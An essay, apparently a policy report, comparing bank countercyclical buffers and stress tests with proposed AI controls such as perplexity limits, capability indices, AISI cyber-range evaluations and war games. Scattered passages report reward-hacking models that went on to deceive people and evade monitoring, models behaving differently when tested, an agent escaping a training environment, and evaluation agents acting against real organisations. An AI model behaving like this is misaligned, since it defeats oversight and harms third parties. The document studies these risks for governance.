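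Repullo and Saurina proposed using GDP growth instead. Drehmann and colleagues replied that business cycles and credit cycles are different. Real credit kept growing in more than half of the recessions they studied, which means that many recessions have no credit shortage for a buffer release to relieve. They also thought the CCyB should protect banks from risks building up in the financial system rather than smooth the whole economy. GDP growth is a poor guide for that purpose because it gives false alarms in more than half of quiet periods.

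Their reply supports using the gap to decide when to raise the buffer, but not when to release it. They accept that the gap is unreliable once a crisis starts, since firms draw on existing credit lines and GDP falls. Credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, react faster but would often have led authorities to release capital at the wrong time. No indicator they examined worked well for both decisions.

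### Why authorities keep some discretion

The Basel Committee expects authorities to calculate the guide and explain their decisions, but does not require them to follow it. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit, but argues that some misunderstand the indicator's role, which is to inform a decision that officials still have to make.

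The UK's experience shows why regulators need the freedom to depart from the formula. The boom before 2008 had pulled up the trend in the credit-to-GDP ratio, so when credit later shrank, the UK's gap fell far below zero and stayed there for years. The formula would have set the CCyB at zero, and the Bank of England had a buffer to release in 2020 only because it had not followed the formula.

Giving officials discretion also carries a risk, because they often delay tightening. Raising requirements in a boom annoys banks and borrowers, and if the policy works, there may be no crisis to justify it. A published guide helps a little, because officials must explain why they are ignoring a warning. A positive neutral rate helps more, because it provides some buffer even if every signal fails.

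### An index of capability surges

For AI, Mehta proposes a similar combination of a published number and official judgement. The Capability Surge Index would measure how fast the combined Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) of the largest developers' leading models has recently risen. Two faster inputs would supplement it: models crossing danger thresholds their developers had declared in advance, and the pace of improvement on standard tests of AI agents. When the index rose quickly, a government coordinator would have to consider tighter controls and publicly explain its decision.

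Mehta would measure the change over weeks to a few quarters, since AI changes faster than credit. The index doesn't yet have thresholds like the Basel guide's 2 and 10 percentage points, and nobody has tested it on past data.

The rule's main input could miss an industry-wide surge in autonomy, because ECAR scores autonomy relative to the industry's leaders. If every large developer doubled its models' autonomy in the same year, the scores would stay the same, and without growth in compute, the industry's total ECAR would not rise. A rule meant to detect dangers building up across many firms should catch this case. The danger thresholds might catch it, but only for dangers that someone had thought to test for.

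Test scores can mislead too, because they have a ceiling. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the best model scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, a gain of about 14 points a year, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By 2025 GPT-4.1 had reached 90.2%, a gain of only about 2 points a year. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there was little left to gain. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. A coordinator who relied on MMLU would have relaxed controls just as progress accelerated. Regularly replacing old tests with harder ones would reduce this problem but make scores harder to compare over time.

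Developers could manipulate the index more easily than banks can manipulate the credit gap. A single bank has little effect on a country's total debt, but one or two developers could account for most of a surge in the index, and they hold the data. Mehta expects some developers to conceal progress or rush to pass a milestone before stricter rules take effect. He proposes audits and penalties for false reports.

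### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a simpler measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models, and inform shared safety standards, by how well the models predict text. Developers first train a model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. This stage is called pretraining. They then test it on text that it has not seen:

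log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, and lower is better. OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. A loss of 0.99 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

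The measure is attractive for unpredictable dangers because it does not require a list of them. In a passage quoted at length in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, without knowing what they will be, and predicts that current ways of checking a model's aims will get worse. Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of the reasoning that models write out.

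Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers agree on evolving limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

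They would have little time to settle these questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier pace, but takes less than five months at the recent one. Banks, by comparison, get up to a year's notice of a rise in the CCyB.

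Different developers' scores are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. One splits it into 130 tokens and scores 0.80, and the other splits it into 160 and scores 0.65. A rule against scores below 0.70 would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this if everyone used the same text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could easily assemble a shared set of texts.

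Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent, because a developer only has to make its model look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, since it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the training code and perhaps retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities.

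### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's loss curve in response. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. But loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers or completed tasks.

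Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, which was 12 points more capable. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large, since Anthropic's best models gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models show the same pattern, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 at almost the same loss.

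Kaplan also objected that developers can change the loss by altering the training data or the test format. And if developers could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. In that stage, models can learn to win rewards without doing what people want. The Chinese blogger 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, cites Anthropic research from 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

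Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining as a problem and suggested using other measurements too, so the two companies may disagree less than they seem to. Kaplan wants to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan also raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies, which neither OpenAI essay mentions. Outside evaluators would fix the proposal's most obvious weakness, which is that each company would score itself on its own private code.

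A limit on loss would probably still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best ones did overall. If that held for the leading developers, two years under a fixed limit would produce about one year of normal progress. The limit could slow progress less than this, because the models in the data were developed without one, when developers had less reason to concentrate on reinforcement learning.

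Larsen and colleagues support a limit for roughly this reason, but they prefer other ways to slow down. Their main concern with a limit is that researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If developers later loosened the limit, or one of them broke it, capabilities could jump. Releasing a CCyB gives banks more room to absorb losses, but loosening a limit on AI could cause the surge it was meant to prevent.

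### Whether AI has a cycle

When a credit boom ends, borrowers default, banks write off bad loans and debt falls, so an authority can reasonably require banks to hold less capital than at the peak. The abilities of the best AI models do not fall in this way, because a developer that has trained a capable model can keep it.

Mehta accepts this and defines the AI cycle by the speed of progress, which does vary. Controls would tighten when progress accelerated and relax when it slowed. Mehta also argues that rules that visibly relax in calm periods are more likely to survive changes of government.

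The available measures give different dates for the fast and slow periods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of the progress came after pretraining. By this measure, 2024 and 2025 were slow, whereas on Epoch AI's index the pace of progress almost doubled in April 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the fast fall in loss since February 2026 may be partly measurement error. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test uses little data.

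A slowdown in AI progress would be a weak reason to relax controls, even if regulators could measure it perfectly. A model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as able to do so in a year when no better model appears. The danger falls only if people use the year to prepare, for example by improving vaccines or fixing software. An accident would be no better a reason to relax controls. A bank authority would release its CCyB in a crisis, but a regulator would more likely respond to an AI accident by tightening controls on developers. OpenAI itself paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent had escaped from a training environment.

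AI controls that never relax would be a permanent requirement, more like the conservation buffer than the CCyB. Their permanence is not a serious objection, since the conservation buffer needs no forecast, but supporters should defend the burden as lasting and not promise relief when progress slows. A better reason to loosen controls would be evidence that safeguards had caught up with capabilities, as Altman and Brockman propose. But perplexity measures only capabilities, and developers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

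## Scenario exercises and model evaluations as stress tests for AI

People who work on AI use "stress test" to mean two things. In a model evaluation, testers probe an AI model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a company's network, or for bad behavior under pressure. In a resilience test, officials or managers ask whether a firm, a sector or a government would cope with a specified shock. Only the resilience test resembles the stress tests that supervisors run on banks.

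A bank stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a given shock. A model evaluation instead examines a possible source of the shock, the model itself. If testers find that a model can break into networks, a hospital learns what kind of attack to expect, but not how long it could treat patients with its computers down.

Bank stress tests also have consequences. Supervisors measure an outcome (the lowest capital ratio), compare it with a pass mark (4.5%) and require a larger capital buffer if the result is weak. An exercise without these parts may still teach its participants a lot, but it doesn't require anyone to hold more in reserve.

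### A severe test that lasted for one use

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the hacking ability of AI models on cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks, built by experts, where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. An early range, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. The attack takes 32 steps and would take human experts about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April 2026.

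AISI meant its next test to be much harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The network belongs to an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research, and security experts reviewed its design. AISI gave three OpenAI models the task of breaking in without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the results:

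| Model | Successful runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a |

Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Both Astra models also did original security research, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer".

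AISI's forecasts show why it is hard to build a lasting test. AISI estimates the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026, every 4.7 months. Later models exceeded even the faster trend. Suppose a designer wants a range that takes five months to build and that models still can't complete a year later. If the length doubles every 8 months, the range needs tasks about four times as long as models can manage when work starts (2^(17/8)). If it doubles every 4.7 months, they must be about twelve times as long (2^(17/4.7)).

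Bank supervisors can make a hypothetical recession deeper by changing a few numbers, whereas AISI has to build another network.

The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. It had automated defences but no security team watching it, and a company with a competent team might catch the same attack early. These flaws matter less for judging the test itself, which can now detect further progress only through falling costs.

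Failures on such a test are less informative than successes. GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken in with more time or different instructions, and AISI has found that giving agents more computing power changes how capable they appear. A model may also act differently when it detects a test. A government that relaxes because a model failed an evaluation therefore makes the same kind of mistake as an investor who trusted Dexia because it had passed its stress test.

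Running an AI evaluation can also cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. By contrast, a bank stress test is a calculation, and the worst it can do is frighten depositors when supervisors publish the results.

Model evaluations can have consequences for the developer. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, and AISI's findings support that rating. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for people who want broader access. But OpenAI wrote the framework itself, and the safeguards don't protect a hospital from an attacker who has an equally capable model without them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin,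 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*), which would require a resilience test.

### War games and what they leave out

The most common way to rehearse an AI crisis is to gather people around a table and ask them what they would do. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, hosted a war game of this kind about a conflict between China and Taiwan. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of the US House of Representatives weighed responses to simulated attacks on American infrastructure.

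AI companies also run private scenario exercises. Raw Story (2026), in *AI brass war-gaming political revolt*, relays an Axios story that leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers have rehearsed for a backlash from the public and Washington after a catastrophe. They mostly have in mind a cyberattack that knocks out services such as banking or the internet. *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) compares the exercises to the Pentagon's war games.

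Both kinds of game are about decisions and politics. Legislators may usefully discover that they lack a power they assumed they had, and executives may learn that they have no plan for a hostile Congress. But the developers' games cover only the threat to the developers themselves, because preparing a company for public anger does not make the banks or the internet easier to restore.

To turn either game into a stress test, the organisers would have to choose a measure beforehand, such as the hours it takes someone with legal authority to order a service to shut down. They would also need a limit on those hours and somebody with a duty to fix whatever caused the delay.

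Some exercises lead to changes. In 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, ran two tabletop exercises on AI incidents with companies and foreign partners. In January 2025 it published a playbook that drew on the exercises and explained how companies and governments could voluntarily share information about such incidents. The playbook is a modest result, and its publication doesn't show whether companies would share information faster in an emergency.

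The record of government exercises in general is discouraging. *Stress Testing Governance* (2022), a law review article, notes that US agencies role-played a deadly pandemic spreading from China the year before COVID-19, and a hurricane striking New Orleans months before Hurricane Katrina. It concludes that such exercises have too often done little to improve readiness, and faults them for a lack of transparency, oversight and imagination.

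In these two cases, the organisers picked almost exactly the right disaster, but the exercises did not lead to enough spare capacity. A lack of imagination therefore does not seem to have been the main problem. This is good evidence for the approach bank regulators took after 2008, because even a correct forecast is of little use if nobody has to hold reserves against it.

Role-play has several limits that better organisation would not remove:

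- A game played once, with one group of people, cannot show how likely its ending is.
- The umpire decides whether a backup works, so the result depends on what the umpire already believes about backups.
- Players know that they will not lose patients, customers or their jobs, and may act more boldly or more calmly than they would in a real emergency.
- Players can count on outside help that others will also need, and the game will reveal the conflict only if the umpire knows how much help there is.

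Organisations can get around the second and fourth limits by having people carry out the response instead of discussing it. An electricity company that restarts part of its grid from a shutdown learns how long that takes, while a discussion would give it only its managers' estimates. Such drills cost more and carry some risk, which is probably why discussion exercises are so much more common.

### Financial supervisors and AI shocks

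Bank supervisors have measures and legal powers that most war games lack, and some politicians want supervisors to use both on AI. The House of Commons Treasury Committee began investigating AI in financial services in February 2025. It received 84 written submissions, plus letters from six large AI and cloud providers, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

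In January 2026 the committee accused UK regulators of a "wait and see" approach. Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026) reports that the committee wanted the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run stress tests designed for AI, so that firms would be readier if automated systems set off a market shock. Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had told the inquiry that such tests could be "extremely valuable". He suggested including AI scenarios in future market-wide tests, according to QA Financial's *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*.

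The committee published the official replies on 16 April (Regulation Tomorrow, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services*, 2026). Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in the Bank's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI but did not promise a separate AI test. Her letter instead describes work on four kinds of shock. The last column of the table below suggests what a test of each could measure.

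| Shock | Work under way in April 2026 | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| A sharp fall in the price of AI-related assets | Scenario analysis to inform the Bank's wider stress tests | Lowest capital ratio |
| AI trading agents that all sell at once | Simulations with foreign authorities | Extra fall in prices |
| Cyberattacks that use new AI tools | Two severe scenarios from an industry taskforce, and AI scenarios for cyber and operational tests | Hours until payments resume |
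| Failure of an AI or cloud supplier | Powers to oversee critical suppliers, though the Treasury had not yet designated any | Hours until firms can work without the supplier |

Existing bank stress tests can handle the first shock well. A bank that lends to a data centre company and is not repaid loses capital as it would on any other bad loan, so it seems sensible to include such losses in the normal test rather than set up a new one.

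Simultaneous selling is harder to test because it appears only when many firms react together. Suppose ten firms each use an AI agent that sells the same amount of bonds once their price has fallen by 5%, and each sale lowers the price by another 1%. A supervisor who tests one firm alone would find a total fall of 6%. If all ten agents sell, the price falls by 15%, and agents with higher thresholds may start selling too. The Bank would use its simulations to look for the conditions in which agents behave alike. It could also use them to explore whether developers should give trading agents goals that take account of public policy.

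Capital helps little with the last two shocks. Even a bank with a CET1 ratio of 15% cannot make payments if its systems are down, so the reserve must be working backups, trained staff and alternative suppliers. The committee wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical by the end of 2026, which would let regulators oversee them directly.

Breeden defended the Bank's pace by pointing to evidence that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. The letter added that the risks could grow rapidly. The evidence on adoption is a reasonable argument against new rules for banks' own use of AI, but a weaker one against preparing tests, because attackers can use AI before banks do and Zero Energy shows how much can change while someone builds a test.

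Concern has since spread beyond the UK. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. His most immediate concern was the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk (FSB, 2026). He asked governments to support the safe release of models as a priority, and asked financial firms to ensure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from attacks.

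The two requests need different tests. Governments can use model evaluations to decide how developers should release a model, but only a resilience test can show whether a bank would recover. The FSB has no power to demand either, and said it was considering what it could do within its mandate. Bailey also warned that investors' growing use of borrowed money, combined with optimism about AI, could amplify a fall in markets. A cyberattack during such a fall would hit firms whose capital was already shrinking, so supervisors have good reason to test the two shocks together.

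### Which lessons from bank tests apply

Supervisors need to know how they will help institutions that fail a stress test before they can run one honestly. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a case study for Microsoft, Judge draws this lesson from the 2009 US bank stress test, when the Treasury already had public money ready for weak banks.

This lesson applies strongly to AI. If a government found that a third of its hospitals could not work without their computers and published the list, attackers would know where to strike, much as depositors learn from published stress tests which banks to leave. The government would need money and repair teams ready beforehand, and would have reason to delay publishing the details. Public money would reassure people less quickly than it did in 2009, because the Treasury could cover a bank's shortfall with a single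 payment, while a hospital needs months to retrain its staff.

Judge also points out that the 2009 scenario could build on hardships the economy was already suffering. Designers of AI tests have no current crisis to copy, although they can start from incidents such as the PHP emergency.

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarizes Judge's study and seven others, on fields from aviation to medicines. It groups bank stress testing with cybersecurity as fields where tests may serve more to produce insights about risk than to trigger enforcement. That describes exploratory bank tests fairly well but fits the main tests badly, because in Judge's account a regulator usually makes a bank that does poorly build up capital by cutting its payouts. Microsoft develops AI and would have to comply with any binding test, so it has an interest in treating tests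 mainly as a source of insight.

Banking also shows the risk of having testers paid by the companies they test. Before 2008, credit rating agencies earned fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated. A few large banks created most of these securities, so losing even one as a customer would have seriously hurt an agency's business. The agencies also advised on how to design securities to earn high ratings, and many of those securities later failed. The market for frontier AI is similarly concentrated, and an evaluation company that depends on fees from three or four developers would face the same pressure to please its customers. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the tester for each model, paying testers from a common levy and forbidding them to sell advice.

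Public testers also have weaknesses. A government office supervised Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and its test was useless. The Irish central bank's tough test of 2011 fits some people's view that independent central banks make better testers, but there are few such cases, and the successful tests often had more public money behind them, which may explain part of their success. A public AI tester would at least need a legal right of access to models, since a developer can shut out a tester that depends on its goodwill.

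The value of secrecy depends on the kind of test. A developer that knows the exact tasks in a model evaluation can train its model to do well on them without making it safer, and a task that leaks onto the internet may end up in training data by accident. Testers should therefore keep the tasks secret and replace them often. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the tests. A fair compromise would be to publish the method in advance and the old tasks once testers have retired them. US bank regulators are still arguing over how much of their own models to disclose.

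The main purpose of a resilience test is to get institutions to prepare for it. If a hospital learns that inspectors will switch off its records system and responds by practising with paper forms, its patients are safer. Only the date needs to be secret, because an institution that knows it can prepare temporarily. Cornett and colleagues found that US banks covered by the early Fed tests paid out less than other banks in the quarter before the test and more in the other quarters. A hospital could likewise bring in extra staff for the week of an announced inspection and send them home afterwards.

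### A specimen AI stress test

This example and its numbers are invented. A health ministry wants to know whether the three hospitals in a region could treat urgent patients if AI-assisted attackers disabled their computers. In its test, all three hospitals lose their records and scheduling systems at once for 72 hours, and outside contractors are too busy to help. Because the test specifies the size of the loss rather than its cause, it would also cover a faulty software update.

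The assumption that all three are hit together is severe but plausible. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, $100,000 would pay for about 600 runs. Real attacks would cost more and fail more often, but cost alone would not limit a capable attacker to one hospital.

The testers divide the 72 hours into six shifts and calculate

score = lowest share of the usual number of urgent patients treated safely in any shift

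The pass mark is 80%. Like the Fed's test, this one counts only the worst period. Each hospital normally treats 100 urgent patients a shift, and its emergency plan allows it to send some to its neighbours:

| Hospital | Patients it can treat itself | Patients it plans to send elsewhere | Score if tested alone | Score if all are tested together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 0 | 85% | 85% |
| B | 70 | 15 | 85% | 70% |
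| C | 60 | 25 | 85% | 60% |

Each hospital would pass if the ministry tested it alone, because its neighbours would be working normally. When the ministry tests all three together, they can treat only 215 of 300 patients, or 72%, and B and C fail.

Within six months, B must add enough emergency capacity for 10 more patients a shift, and C for 20. They could train more staff to work on paper, keep a separate copy of essential records, or make an agreement with a hospital outside the region that uses different software. Until they pass a second test, they may not abolish more of their manual procedures. This restriction resembles the limit on a weak bank's dividends, because it stops a hospital from saving money by running down a reserve that is already too small. The ministry pays for the improvements from a fund that software suppliers and AI developers pay into.

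Independent testers pick an unannounced day within a published three-month period. They use actors and copies of records while real patients stay on the working system. This protects patients but probably raises the scores, since staff who know that nobody can die will make fewer mistakes. The ministry could set a higher pass mark to compensate, but it would have to guess how much higher.

It publishes the method and the regional total at once, and each hospital's weaknesses only after the hospital has fixed them.

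The choice of 72 hours is also a judgement. A reverse version of the test would leave the systems off until each hospital's score fell below 80%. Hospital B might last 30 hours and Hospital A five days. A result in hours has no ceiling, so the ministry could keep using the test as hospitals improved. AISI, by contrast, needs a new range because two models have solved the old one.

The ministry would need other tests for other harms. If someone used AI to make a dangerous pathogen, hospitals might run out of beds and medicines while their computers worked perfectly, and being able to work on paper for 30 hours would not make up for 50 missing beds.

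## How bank rules and AI safety commitments have changed over time

Reserves help only if they last until they are needed. A hospital can pass a test and then let its paper procedures lapse, and a regulator can lower capital requirements years before the next crisis. US authorities have loosened their bank rules several times since 2018, and the Bank of England plans to lower its requirements too, although most of the capital added after 2008 remains. Voluntary AI commitments have a much shorter history, and one of the best known lasted less than three years.

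### American rules from 2018 to 2020

After the crisis, Congress ordered stricter standards for every bank with assets above $50 billion. In May 2018, a new law raised that threshold to $250 billion and let the Fed decide which standards to keep for banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Fed chose to test most of these banks only every other year, which is why it tested 22 banks in 2025 and 32 in 2026. Silicon Valley Bank was one of the banks that benefited from the higher threshold. The law also cut the minimum number of scenarios in each test from three to two, according to *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024) by Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation at the Fed from 2009 to 2017.

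In March 2019 the Fed gave up most of its power to fail banks in its stress tests on qualitative grounds. Until then, it could block a bank's dividends and share buybacks if the bank was bad at judging its own risks, even if its projected capital was high enough. It did this to Citigroup in 2014. The power was useful against unforeseen shocks, because a bank that understands its own business should cope better with an untested scenario.

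The stress capital buffer of 2020 removed the qualitative objection altogether and left supervisors to judge banks' planning in ordinary examinations. It also made the calculation more lenient, because the old test assumed that a bank would make all its planned payouts, including buybacks, while the new buffer adds only four quarters of dividends. Barr said the Fed was responding to banks' complaints that the old system was subjective and hard to predict. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, had warned in July 2019 that tests that did not evolve risked "breeding complacency from both supervisors and banks".

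### The final rules of September 2026

In December 2024, bank trade associations sued the Fed, seeking more than the changes it had just promised. They argued that its stress test scenarios should go through notice and comment, in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule and considers the public's objections before adopting it. American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years* reported that the Fed had promised its changes partly because of what it called recent changes in administrative law.

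On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) announced final changes to make its stress test more transparent and the resulting capital requirements less volatile. According to the Chinese news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍), the Fed will invite comments each year on its scenarios and on any important changes to its models. From 2028, it will base a bank's buffer on the average of its two latest results. One change makes the test harder, because banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks and the worse result will count.

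The Fed expects the changes to reduce yearly swings in capital requirements by about half without materially changing their overall level. The reduction in swings is plausible, because averaging alone would halve the typical swing if each year's result were unrelated to the last. But averaging delays the response to a real increase in risk. If a bank's projected fall in capital has been 3 percentage points for years and then jumps to 5, the two-year average rises only to 4 in the first year.

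### Whether predictable tests lose their force

Banks argue for openness partly on grounds of fairness, because a stress test result can stop a bank from paying billions of dollars to its shareholders, and the bank could not examine the whole model that produced it. The trade associations also say that openness makes the test more accurate and helps banks plan their capital. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, wants to reduce "unnecessary volatility" while keeping the tests rigorous, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed supervisory shift toward transparency could steady markets and credit outlook*. This is a reasonable aim, since a jump in a bank's requirement caused by a change in the Fed's scenario reflects little about the bank itself.

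Barr, the only governor to vote against the final rules, expects the comments to lower requirements, because banks will object to the parts of a model that overstate their losses and keep quiet about the parts that understate them. Banks could also exploit what they learn. In the late 2010s, some bought contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and buying them reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But the contracts were short-term, and renewing them as a real recession approached would have been extremely expensive.

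Barr calculated that if the Fed had used its proposed loss models in 2024 or 2025, banks' projected capital ratios would have been about one percentage point higher, equivalent to roughly $115 billion. The Fed answered that changes to its model of banks' income would largely offset this increase. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the income model relies on the banks' own estimates.

In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) also presented the Fed's decision to freeze the buffers until 2027 as proof that public comment was making the tests stagnate. The freeze does show that the procedure causes delay, but it is weak evidence of lower capital. The 2026 test projected a smaller fall in capital than other recent tests, so updating the buffers would probably not have raised requirements overall.

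The two sides disagree most about whether uncertainty is useful. Banks that cannot predict their next requirement hold extra capital. The banks consider this a waste, while Barr considers it protection that will shrink as the tests become routine. Barr has the better argument for unforeseen shocks, since banks cannot review the scenario of a real crisis in advance. It is less clear that unpredictable regulation is the best way to get banks to hold more capital, since a regulator could require more directly.

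Tarullo blames the Fed's habits as well as the banks' lobbying. Government agencies tend to settle into routines, especially when every change has legal consequences. The Fed created its annual test because an improvised one worked so well in 2009. When the pandemic came in 2020, the annual routine seems to have discouraged the Fed from quickly running another special test, or at least delayed it. Tarullo would like a test that changes often and sets capital requirements, but doubts that any Fed leadership could sustain one.

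Tarullo therefore leans, reluctantly, towards separating the two. Regulators would raise fixed capital requirements to replace the lost buffer, and supervisors could then test banks against any scenario they chose. Barr proposed much the same in 2025. Banks would get the certainty they want, and supervisors could still surprise them. This seems better suited to unforeseen shocks than the arrangement the Fed adopted. But requirements would be less closely matched to each bank's risks, and senior people at the Fed and the banks might pay less attention to a test that no longer affected payouts.

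Regulators can also reduce fixed requirements. In November 2025, US regulators loosened the leverage ratio for the largest banks, over Barr's dissent (Federal Reserve, 2025). In a June 2026 speech, *Deregulating in a Financial Boom*, Barr (2026) estimated that all the changes made or proposed so far would reduce the required capital of the eight largest US banks by 6%, or $60 billion. Supervision had weakened at the same time. By the end of 2025, the largest banks had about half as many formal warnings outstanding as in 2024.

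A 6% cut of $60 billion still leaves about $940 billion of required capital. According to Barr, large banks' common equity ratios have risen from roughly 5% in the crisis to 12% or more. The reforms have mostly survived so far, though Barr has good reason to worry about where they are heading. He argues that as time passes, people underestimate the chance of another crisis and forget how much damage the last one did.

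### The Bank of England's plans

The UK has moved in the same direction, but more cautiously. In November 2026, a year after cutting its benchmark for Tier 1 capital from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets, the Bank of England proposed lowering actual requirements to match. Morningstar's *Bank of England Proposes Cut to U.K. Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) puts the reduction for major banks at about half a percentage point in normal times. Banks could use the freed capital for lending, dividends or buybacks. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reports an estimate that the wider reforms could release £175 billion of lending capacity.

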